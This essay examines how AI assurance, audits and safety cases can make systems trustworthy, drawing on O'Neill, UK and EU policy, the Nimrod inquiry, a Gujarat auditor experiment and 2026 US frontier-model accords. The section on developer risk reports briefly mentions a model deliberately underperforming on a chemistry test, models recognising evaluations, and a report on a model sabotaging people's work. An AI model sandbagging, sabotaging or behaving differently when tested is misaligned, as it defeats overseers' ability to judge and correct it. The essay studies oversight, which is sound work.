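Most users will never read a validation study, and few could judge one. Even experts may be unable to review the evidence when they use a system. As Ferrario and Hatherley note, a doctor treating an emergency may have the right to see a system's update notes but no realistic chance of reading them. People in either situation have to rely on an expert's reading of the evidence, so they must judge the expert instead of the system.

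Goldman suggested in a 2001 paper that novices choosing between experts who disagree consider how well the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them and how often they have been right before. The decorator can use some of these criteria, for example by finding out whether a reviewer earns money from the chatbot's maker. She can also ask whether several favourable reviews rest on separate tests, because ten reviewers who all repeat the company's benchmark score give her only one piece of evidence. How well an expert argues is a less reliable guide, especially now that any chatbot can argue fluently for either side.

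She can also ask what the evidence is about without understanding how it was produced. She needs no statistics to see that an evaluation of last year's version, or of employees' returns, does not answer her question. She can also ask how many systems have failed the test, which is a simple way to judge its likelihood ratio. If none ever has, a pass probably means little.

For modest claims, she can gather some evidence herself. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is right either 90% or 60% of the time, with both equally likely, and she checks five of its answers against the official guidance. A 90% chatbot would get all five right 59% of the time, and a 60% chatbot only 8% of the time. If all five are right, the chance that she has the 90% chatbot rises from 50% to 88%. She should choose questions like those on her own return, including some hard ones, and check again after an update or at the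 start of a new tax year.

Checking a sample of answers won't work for failures that are rare and severe. Five good answers about headaches are almost no evidence that a medical chatbot will recognise the one headache in thousands that needs an ambulance, and an expert with 3,000 good answers would not have much more. It is better for a user to limit the harm a mistake can do. She can use the chatbot to understand a diagnosis or prepare questions for her doctor, and call the emergency number about a sudden, severe headache whatever the chatbot tells her.

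## Assurance programmes that aim at trustworthiness

Most users can't run hundreds of tests, so somebody has to test systems for them and tell them the result. Assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system meets stated criteria. In the lecture to auditors, O'Neill says that systems of accountability, including audit, should make people act in a more trustworthy way, because those who fail will suffer for it, and should give outsiders evidence they can use when deciding whom to trust.

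A system of accountability can fail to make people more trustworthy, or fail to help others judge whether they are. When officials judge schools by exam results, teachers have a strong incentive to teach to the exam, which can damage the education that the results are meant to measure. Medical consent forms don't help patients judge their doctors, because patients can't understand the forms. The doctors are probably trustworthy, and O'Neill thinks a short, honest account of the treatment might earn more trust. School league tables are much easier to read, but only because they treat a good grade in one subject as equal to a good grade in any other.

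O'Neill rejects writing a technical report for experts and a cheerful leaflet for everyone else, which she calls "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". A one-page summary of test results can inform the decorator about her chatbot only if the summary becomes less favourable when the results are worse.

O'Neill also notes that polls generally showed trust falling during the decades when accountability became stricter, and she suspects that stricter accountability was the wrong remedy. She may be right, but by her own argument polls can't show that, because stricter audits may also have exposed people who never deserved trust.

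### Survey trust as a target

Governments and companies often hope that assurance will raise public trust, which they measure with surveys. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The figure was 79% in Nigeria and 25% in Finland. People in both countries can use many of the same chatbots, so most of this gap probably comes from differences between the people rather than the systems.

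In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years, even though the systems became much more capable. People may have learned more about AI's mistakes or read alarming news. We can't tell which from their answers, because attitudes, as O'Neill puts it, "float free of evidence". The decorator can turn out to be wrong if she judges that her chatbot is right about home offices, but her general attitude to AI contains no claim that anyone could check.

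Gillespie and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Of eight safeguards, the most popular was a right to opt out of having their data used (86%), and the least popular was assurance by an independent third party (74%). A company that wanted a better score would therefore prioritise the opt-out over independent assurance, even though the opt-out improves privacy without making a diagnosis more likely to be correct.

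In the survey's statistical model, the strongest predictor of trust was a combination of believing that current laws make AI safe and having confidence in the institutions that develop and use it. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expecting benefits from AI and 0.11 for knowledge and training. Yet 83% of people were not aware of any law or policy on AI in their own country. Since 43% thought the existing laws adequate, at least a quarter of respondents seem to have approved of laws they were not aware of. The survey collected people's answers at only one time, so the model doesn't show that better laws would raise trust. If these beliefs do raise trust, advertising the existing laws might work as well as improving them.

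### Justified trust in UK policy

In 2021, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*. Its stated aim is "justified trust", which requires both that people trust a system and that the system deserves it.

CDEI's definition, read literally, matches what philosophers call well-grounded trust, which can be a matter of luck. But CDEI clearly wants trust to come from evidence, because it says organisations must solve two problems. The information problem is finding out reliably whether a system is trustworthy, and the communication problem is getting that evidence to people in a form they can use.

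CDEI borrows its model of assurance from accounting. An assurer examines an agreed subject for somebody else's benefit, compares the evidence with suitable criteria and states a conclusion. The assurance method has to fit the subject. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a precise requirement, can't guarantee that a system's decisions are fair, because people disagree about what fairness requires. CDEI also warns of "ethics washing", in which companies pay for assurance of whatever affects their reputation and neglect the rest.

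The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) now runs this work. The minister's foreword to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) describes assurance as a way to measure and communicate trustworthiness. The report's main findings are that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,572 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy, and that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. These are reasonable measures for a market study, but all of them could rise while assurers approved bad systems, and lenient assurers might even attract more customers.

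DSIT also found that most buyers want assurance to protect their reputations, which is the kind of demand CDEI had worried about. In focus groups, members of the public judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. Such "shortcuts" can be an effective way to build trust, as DSIT concludes, but a certification mark should disappear when accuracy drops, like the hospital's green badge.

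The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledges that the quality of the assurance services on sale is "currently unclear". According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the National Physical Laboratory and AISI are now leading work on innovation and measurement, which may produce more useful figures.

### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

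Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, criticise the European Commission for treating a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Their criticism concerns the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which required a high-risk system to pass an assessment before going on sale and any remaining risk to be "acceptable". For many systems, the developer could carry out the assessment itself.

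Deciding what is acceptable takes more than technical expertise. An engineer may show that a system wrongly accuses 2% of benefit claimants of fraud, but her training doesn't equip her to decide whether claimants should have to accept that. Laux and colleagues also argue that trustworthiness has to be maintained through repeated checks, communication and accountability, so it makes little sense to label a complex system trustworthy before anyone has used it. They warn that people may base their trust on the wrong things. For example, citizens may be reassured by a human's involvement in a decision even if that person has almost no effect on it.

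Laux and colleagues also doubted that the Act would raise public trust. They reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector, and none of the empirical studies they analysed most closely had participants from the EU.

The adopted Act still requires developers to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it also requires much else, including human oversight, risk management throughout a system's life and monitoring after sale. The proposal had similar rules. Ferrario describes the 2019 expert group's guidelines, with their seven requirements for trustworthy AI, as the backbone of the Act's approach. So the Act treats trustworthiness partly as a continuing process, even if a system gets approval at a single moment.

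One possible reply draws on *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, in which Ho and Caals (2024) describe the Act's requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness". These vary with a system's level of risk, and developers, users and regulators share the task of checking them. On this reading, acceptable risk is a sign of trustworthiness and need not be its definition. Similarly, passing a roadworthiness test does not make a car safe, but the test keeps many dangerous cars off the road. Ho and Caals accept that the standard proxies are inadequate for experimental uses, such as supervised trials of new systems, and that regulators will have to learn as they go.

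This seems a good answer to the complaint about meaning, because no law could enforce trustworthiness without a proxy for it. It also creates an obligation to check the proxies. If approved systems harmed people as often as rejected ones would have, the approval would be worthless, however carefully everyone had followed the procedure.

The reply does not settle who should decide what is acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that judgements about acceptable risk will not make AI more trustworthy unless the people who make them have legitimacy. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) object to certifying trustworthiness at all. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that emphasises relationships within a community, and argue that trust grows when developers work with communities over a long time. They say that lists of principles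 let organisations claim to be ethical without changing what they do.

Communities can help decide which errors matter most. Benefit claimants, for example, may know that a frozen payment means missed rent, which an engineer may not have considered. But consultation won't show how often the system makes mistakes, so it can't replace testing.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear engineers and oil companies used them long before AI developers did. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the UK began to require a safety case for every offshore installation. The operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, rather than just show that it follows a general list of rules.

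Suppose a health service wants to offer an AI tool that tells adults with new symptoms whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or stay at home. The service's telephone nurses miss 2% of emergencies. Before testing starts, the service decides to release the tool only if it can show, with 95% confidence, that the tool misses less than 1% of emergencies.

The case begins with the main **claim** that version 3 of the tool is acceptably safe for adults in this region to use when deciding how urgently they need care. The claim covers only that version, group and use. Four smaller claims support it, each with its own **evidence**. The results in this example are invented.

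| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool misses less than 1% of emergencies | It missed one of 600 emergencies taken from hospital records |
| It seldom sends people to hospital needlessly | It did so in 4% of minor cases, compared with 6% for the nurses |
| It refers questions about children to a nurse | It did so in all 500 attempts to make it answer |
| Staff would notice a fault and withdraw the tool | In a rehearsal, they found a planted fault and switched the tool off within four hours |

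The **argument** is the reasoning from the evidence to the smaller claims, and from those claims to the main one. With one miss in 600 cases, the service can be 95% confident that the tool misses less than about 0.8% of such emergencies, which meets the criterion. The four smaller claims support the main one only if they cover every serious way the tool could harm someone. If it could also leak patients' records, the case would need a fifth claim.

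A **defeater** is a reason that, if true, would undermine part of the case. It may show that a claim is false, that some evidence is unreliable, or that good evidence doesn't support the claim. In this example, one of the nurses points out that the hospital records were written by doctors, who had already asked the right questions and recorded the important facts in medical language. A frightened man at home might type only that he feels sick and his arm is a bit funny. Even if the tool is excellent at assessing doctors' descriptions, that doesn't show that it can assess what patients write.

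In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reported an experiment that supports her worry. Language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of medical scenarios when given the full text, but members of the public who worked through the scenarios with the same models identified a relevant condition less than 35% of the time.

The health service therefore asks 200 volunteers to imagine having an emergency and describe it to the tool in their own words. The tool misses 12, or 6%. If 200 users had an emergency each week, the tool would miss about 12 of them and the nurses about four. The nurse was right, and the **decision** has to be not to release the tool, despite its good results on minor cases and children's questions.

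The developers then change the tool so that it asks about each warning sign. The service has to test it on new volunteers, because the developers have studied the first 200 descriptions and may have fixed the tool only for those cases. With 500 new volunteers, the tool can meet the criterion if it misses no more than one emergency.

Not every defeater blocks release. For example, a doctor might notice that the hospital records used to test the tool come from the winter and include no heatstroke. The service could wait until summer to collect some cases, or it could narrow the claim by having the tool refer to a nurse anyone who has been out in the heat. Either way, it should record her doubt so that nobody later assumes the tests covered heatstroke.

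### A safety case that reassured people wrongly

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people working on it generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry's team then classed the risk of the kind of fire that probably destroyed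 the aircraft as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

The safety case was worse than useless because it gave people a reason to stop looking for faults. It failed at both of the tasks O'Neill sets out, making the aircraft trustworthy and helping people judge whether it was. The engineers did not fix the fault, and the crews had no way of learning that the aircraft was dangerous.

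In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because engineers whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

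If a team would have produced a convincing safety case whether or not the aircraft was safe, the case provides almost no evidence of safety (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Defenders of safety cases can answer that confirmation bias affects every method, and that an explicit argument at least gives critics something to challenge. The nurse could find the weak step in the medical tool's case because somebody had written it down. Leveson seems right about cases that only their supporters examine, which suggests assigning someone else to look for flaws in them.

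Haddon-Cave recommended, among other things, that safety cases be shorter, easier to understand, and renamed "risk cases". A new name wouldn't have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, but a team that has to list an aircraft's risks may find it harder to start by assuming that it is safe.

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, requires people writing an assurance case to look for defeaters, or objections to the case, and answer them. They keep the answered defeaters in the document so that later reviewers can see what they considered. They state any doubts they can't remove as risks, which the decision-maker has to accept or reject. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite, as a likelihood ratio does. They want assessors to continue until they are confident that no credible new information would change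 the decision.

That is a demanding standard, and nobody can prove they have met it. A team could also fill its records with weak objections and answer them all. A reviewer can check for this by asking what the objections changed. In the medical example, one objection led to a new test that stopped the release, and another led to a narrower claim. If a long list of objections never changed anything, the team probably didn't try hard to find good ones.

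### Risk reports from AI developers

AI developers have begun to write documents of this kind about their most capable models. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe four arguments that a developer could use to show that a model won't cause a catastrophe:

- **Inability:** the model couldn't do it even if it tried.
- **Control:** outside safeguards, such as monitoring, would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could do it but will reliably behave well.
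- **Deference:** other AI systems that people have good reason to believe judge it to be safe.

Inability is the simplest of these to argue for, but the argument stops holding as models become more capable. It also fails if a model deliberately does badly on tests, as o3 did on the chemistry test. Evaluation awareness undermines the trustworthiness argument, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in use.

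Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous levels of ability. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers large internal deployments. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. It judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. Alongside the report, Anthropic published reviews by an internal team and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, including the reviewers' disagreements with the report. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also openly acknowledged an unresolved defeater concerning evaluation awareness.

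The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to explain to regulators why a model's risks are acceptable, and to describe the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is useful because it makes developers identify what could invalidate their explanation before it happens.

These reports improve on general promises about safety, but it is much harder to say what would make one of them fail. The health service had a 1% limit and a way to measure it, whereas no one has agreed how low "very low" is or which test result would rule it out. Developers may be unable to give a meaningful number for an event that has never happened, but they could still say in advance which findings would make them delay a release, such as a model sabotaging its work in a single realistic test.

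### Tying assurance to trustworthiness

**Assurance programmes should set their criteria before testing.** The health service chose its 1% limit before it had any results. If it had waited, it might have been tempted to choose a limit the tool had already met. A criterion also has to specify which cases count. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) points out that the draft EU Act never mentioned the random character of statistical testing. A tool that misses 1% of the emergencies its developers happened to collect may miss far more of those that users have. A better criterion for the medical tool would be that it misses less than 1% of emergencies, with 95% confidence, when randomly chosen adults describe them in their own words. That criterion would have exposed the problem with the hospital records before anyone ran a test.

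**Assurers should be able to fail a system.** Assurance changes what developers do only if a bad result has consequences for them, such as losing the right to release the system. A regulator could also test the assurers by secretly sending them sound systems and deliberately damaged copies. If an assurer passed 19 of 20 sound systems and five of 20 damaged ones, its pass would have a likelihood ratio of 95% ÷ 25%, or 3.8, meaning that a sound system was 3.8 times as likely to pass as a damaged one. O'Neill thinks research on whether accountability secures trustworthy performance would be much more useful than surveys of trust, and this test would be one way to do it. DSIT could publish such ratios alongside the number of assurance firms and jobs.

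If the repaired tool misses one emergency in the 500 new tests, the service can release it, but should state its limits on the page where people use it: it missed one emergency in 500 tests, it is not for children, and nobody has tested it on heatstroke. O'Neill wanted patients to have this kind of short, honest account. The service should also make the full safety case available, so that doctors and journalists can look for defeaters it missed.

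Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that customers request monitoring after release less than any other assurance service. The medical tool's approval should lapse when the developer replaces the underlying model or the service offers the tool to a new group of people. Repeating all 500 tests after every small change would cost too much. The service could decide in advance to run the full set for a new model and 100 cases for a change of wording, followed by the full set if the tool misses any. Ibrahim and colleagues' results on warmth are a reason to test even changes of wording.

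**An assurance programme should report bad news as clearly as good news.** If the service finds, three months after release, that the tool missed six of the last 200 emergencies (3%), it should say so as prominently as it announced the original result, and send people to the nurses until it has found the cause. This may well reduce trust. Laux and colleagues mention that when the UK required detailed annual reports on the use of animals in laboratories, the reports seem only to have increased public mistrust of scientists. This is evidence against using such reports to raise trust, but it doesn't show that they misled anyone.

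The service can check whether its reports inform people by adapting the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for interfaces. It could show some volunteers the report in which the tool missed one emergency in 500 and others the report in which it missed six in 200, then ask both groups whether they would rely on the tool for chest pain. If 70% of the first group and 66% of the second say yes, the reports are reassuring people regardless of what they contain, and the service should rewrite them. If 15% of the second group say yes, most readers have understood that they should call a nurse.

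## Independence and accountability of those who give assurance

A clear report on a medical tool is useful to a patient only if she has reason to believe the people who wrote it. Suppose the decorator's chatbot has a certificate from an assurance firm the decorator has never heard of. She wanted a certificate because she couldn't judge the chatbot, but she can't judge the firm either. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* points out that even a rigorous evaluation may achieve little if people have no confidence in the assurer's impartiality, competence and professionalism.

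### Who checks the assurer

An accreditation body might vouch for the firm, but then the decorator needs a reason to believe the accreditation body. O'Neill has observed that making a chain of guarantees longer doesn't improve it unless it ends in a source people can trust.

Doubt about an assurer makes its certificates weaker evidence. If a careful assurer passes 95% of sound systems and 25% of damaged ones, and the decorator starts with even odds, a certificate leaves her 79% sure that the chatbot is sound. If she instead thinks there is a 50% chance that the assurer passes anything its clients submit, she would expect sound chatbots to get a certificate 97.5% of the time and damaged ones 62.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio then drops from 3.8 to about 1.6, and the certificate leaves her only 61% sure.

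If an accreditation body struck off enough lenient firms that she could be 90% confident this one was careful, the figure would rise to 75%. If the body accredited every applicant, the figure would stay at 61%. So another layer of checking is worth paying for only if it changes which firms stay in business or how they behave.

The chain can end at something outsiders can check, such as a published count of the damaged systems each assurer caught. It can also end at somebody who pays for mistakes. An insurer that has to cover a hospital's losses from a faulty diagnostic system has a good reason to find out whether the assurer did its job. Partnership on AI proposes requiring assurers to carry professional indemnity insurance once the market is mature enough to offer it. Insurance wouldn't help much where victims can't claim, or where the losses would be too large for any insurer to pay.

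### How assurance fails

The client usually chooses and pays the assurer, which can cause problems even without bribery. Clients that fail an assessment can hire another firm the next year, so strict firms tend to lose customers to lenient ones. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor asks for rules partly because they would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

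Clients can also keep bad findings private. Suppose a company with a bad chatbot hires three assurers, each of which has a 25% chance of passing it, and publishes only favourable reports. If the assurers' mistakes are independent, the company has a 58% chance of getting at least one pass. A sound chatbot would almost certainly get one, so a published pass is about 1.7 times as likely for a sound chatbot as for a bad one, even though all three assurers were careful. Requiring companies to register every assessment before it starts would prevent this, because people could then ask about missing reports.

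The scope of an assessment may be too narrow. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she might profit from stricter rules, but New York City already requires an audit with a narrow scope. Under a 2021 law, employers who use automated hiring tools must get an annual independent bias audit and publish a summary. The audit compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, but it needn't cover age, disability, or whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

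Employers in New York also decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported finding 18 audits in a search of 391 employers. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it didn't cover them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

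Another failure occurs when an assurer has helped to build what it assesses. Desai gives the case of a firm that designs a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them. To report a fault, the firm would have to criticise its own work, and it may also want to keep the design business. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from selling it other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors.

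Finally, the assurer may not have enough access. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished model won't learn that staff ignored an earlier warning about it. A company that controls access can get a favourable report by showing the evaluator only the parts that work, without influencing what she writes.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different arrangements make assurers more honest comes from an experiment on industrial pollution in India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

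The state of Gujarat already required many factories to hire a private auditor each year, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to be certified and employ qualified staff. Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues left about half of 473 plants under this system. For the other half, they changed several things together over two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants no longer chose their own.
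- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers went back and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement.

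A clean report from these auditors was almost no evidence that a plant was within the limit. Even if every plant they reported as over the limit was over it, they passed 52 of every 59 offenders, or 88%. A compliant plant was therefore at most about 1.1 times as likely to pass as an offender. Before reading a report, the regulator could have put the chance that a plant was within the limit at 41%, and a clean report would have raised it to 44%.

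The new arrangements made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. So the same people reported more truthfully when they had less to lose by doing so, and the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

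Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most reason to fear the regulator once it knew their true pollution levels.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. A calculation suggests why they might work better together. Suppose an assurer will lose £200,000 of future work if it fails a client, and that a false pass will cost it £1 million if an inspector discovers it. If inspectors recheck 5% of its passes and always find the false ones, a false pass costs it £50,000 on average, much less than the £200,000 it keeps. Inspectors would have to recheck more than 20% of passes to make failing the client the cheaper choice. But if somebody else assigns the assurer's clients at random, failing one loses it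 no future work, and rechecking 5% is enough.

In a separate experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, the same four economists tested what happened when the regulator inspected some plants about twice as often as usual. Inspectors found more violations, but the regulator rarely imposed further penalties because it reserved them for extreme cases. Average pollution hardly changed, which suggests that more checking is of little use if nobody acts on the results.

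### What carries over to AI

An AI assurer that wants to be hired again has much the same incentives as an auditor in Gujarat, and probably has more room for judgement when it writes its report. Certification did not keep the Gujarat auditors honest, so there is little reason to expect that certification alone will keep AI assurers honest.

Rechecking may even be easier for AI. By the time a second engineer climbs a chimney, the smoke has changed, whereas a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first team tested. If the first team reported 10 errors in 1,000 answers and a second team finds 30 on similar questions, the difference is too large to be chance. (One error against three in 100 answers would mean little.)

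Other parts of the Gujarat reform carry over less well to AI. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant and an accepted way to measure it, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, so two honest teams might disagree. A model might also recognise that it is being tested, whereas in a factory the staff can recognise an inspection but the chimney being measured can't. Finally, the regulator could measure pollution afterwards to see whether the reform had worked, but we can't judge AI assurance by waiting for a series of catastrophes and counting them.

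Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors to assign to them, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and few organisations have the skill to evaluate them. With only three evaluators, random assignment would not make any of them anonymous or replaceable.

The experiment applies best to ordinary products like the decorator's tax chatbot, the hospital's diagnostic tool and the software that screens job applicants. There are many of them, their errors can be counted, and a regulator could charge every seller a fee and assign the assurers itself. For frontier models, it is more realistic to pay evaluators from a common fund and have a second team repeat part of their work.

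### Professional standards

The UK has chosen to develop a market in assurance. The government says in the foreword to its September 2025 roadmap that the industry could add more than £18.8 billion a year to the economy by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. That is almost three times the figure DSIT published the year before. Outside assurers are still a relatively small part of the market. They sell their services to the companies that build or use AI, so the client appoints the assurer, pays it and normally decides who sees the report.

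To improve quality, the roadmap proposed a consortium that would work towards a code of ethics, a skills framework, and terms on which clients would give assurers the information they need. The government launched it in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for IT. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), its aims are to build trust in AI and help the economy grow. Meeting those aims would not show whether assurers' reports are right, and neither do DSIT's figures for firms and jobs.

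The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and considers whether turning it into a profession would help. Partnership on AI proposes doing this through professional bodies that would vet applicants, test their competence regularly and publish a register of members. These bodies would also hear complaints, protect whistleblowers, review members' work and publish the results of disciplinary cases. Assurers' contracts with clients would let the bodies see confidential information when they needed it.

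Access to client files matters most here. A disciplinary panel that can't see the evidence behind a report can punish an assurer for rudeness or missed deadlines, but it can seldom tell whether the assurer passed a system that should have failed. With the files, the panel could run rechecks similar to those in Gujarat. The proposals are weaker on financial independence, because even a highly qualified registered assurer would still depend on its clients for its next contract.

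### American laws and bills

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, lays the groundwork for outside audits but does not require them. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. A developer can therefore comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators, though it may be reluctant to disclose this.

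Another Californian bill, SB 813, proposed in 2025 that private organisations should certify AI models and that certified developers should get some protection from lawsuits. Such protection gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to seek the most lenient certifier.

The discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte published in June, contains a section on audits by independent verification organisations, outside bodies that certify models against particular claims or requirements. The next section would protect whistleblowers from retaliation. This complements audits because an employee may know about a problem that the company did not show the auditor.

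The federal government has also begun to review frontier models itself, under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The framework was confidential, and the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish it. The case for publishing it is good, because outsiders can't tell what a model has passed if the criteria are secret. Some of a review's findings may still need to stay secret.

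### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

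1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
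4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This resembles how companies arrange their financial audits. One advantage is that a board committee may listen to an auditor whom the managers would rather ignore. But the four layers include no equivalent of the body that inspects financial auditors in the United States, and none of them involves publishing the auditor's findings.

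Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the commitment with assessments of very different quality. The accord also creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

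Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the signatories, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If only the board sees an audit report, the public learns that an audit took place but not what it found, which gives people no reason for such confidence.

In December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

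Under these dates, the companies hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. The standards are also internal, so each company could be audited against criteria it wrote itself. A company with strict standards might then get a worse report than a company with lax ones. Readers can compare the audits only if the companies also publish their standards, or agree on common ones at the regular meetings the accord provides for.

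### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic, one of the signatories, has gone further than the accord requires. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it can't make all its safety information public because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders who have seen the information can instead publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

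This deals with limited access, but it makes the public more dependent on METR, because readers have to take more of the evaluator's reasoning on trust when the evidence is secret. METR has said that developers do not pay it for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. The lack of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs a developer's permission to do further evaluations.

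More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out terms for evaluators working inside AI developers in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full control over what they write, no other significant business with the developer, and no payment that depends on their findings. Each developer should admit several evaluation organisations and let them state any disagreements with one another or with its staff. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence, with redactions limited in time and purpose. They should also have the same access as a highly privileged employee and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

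Requiring protected funding matters more than banning payment by result. Auditors in Gujarat had an incentive to issue clean reports even without a contract that paid for them, because the firms they audited would choose the next year's auditor.

Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. This partnership looks like the other commercial business that the letter's signatories want to exclude. Accenture's evaluators may be honest, but outsiders would have more reason to believe a favourable report from an organisation that wasn't building a business on the product.

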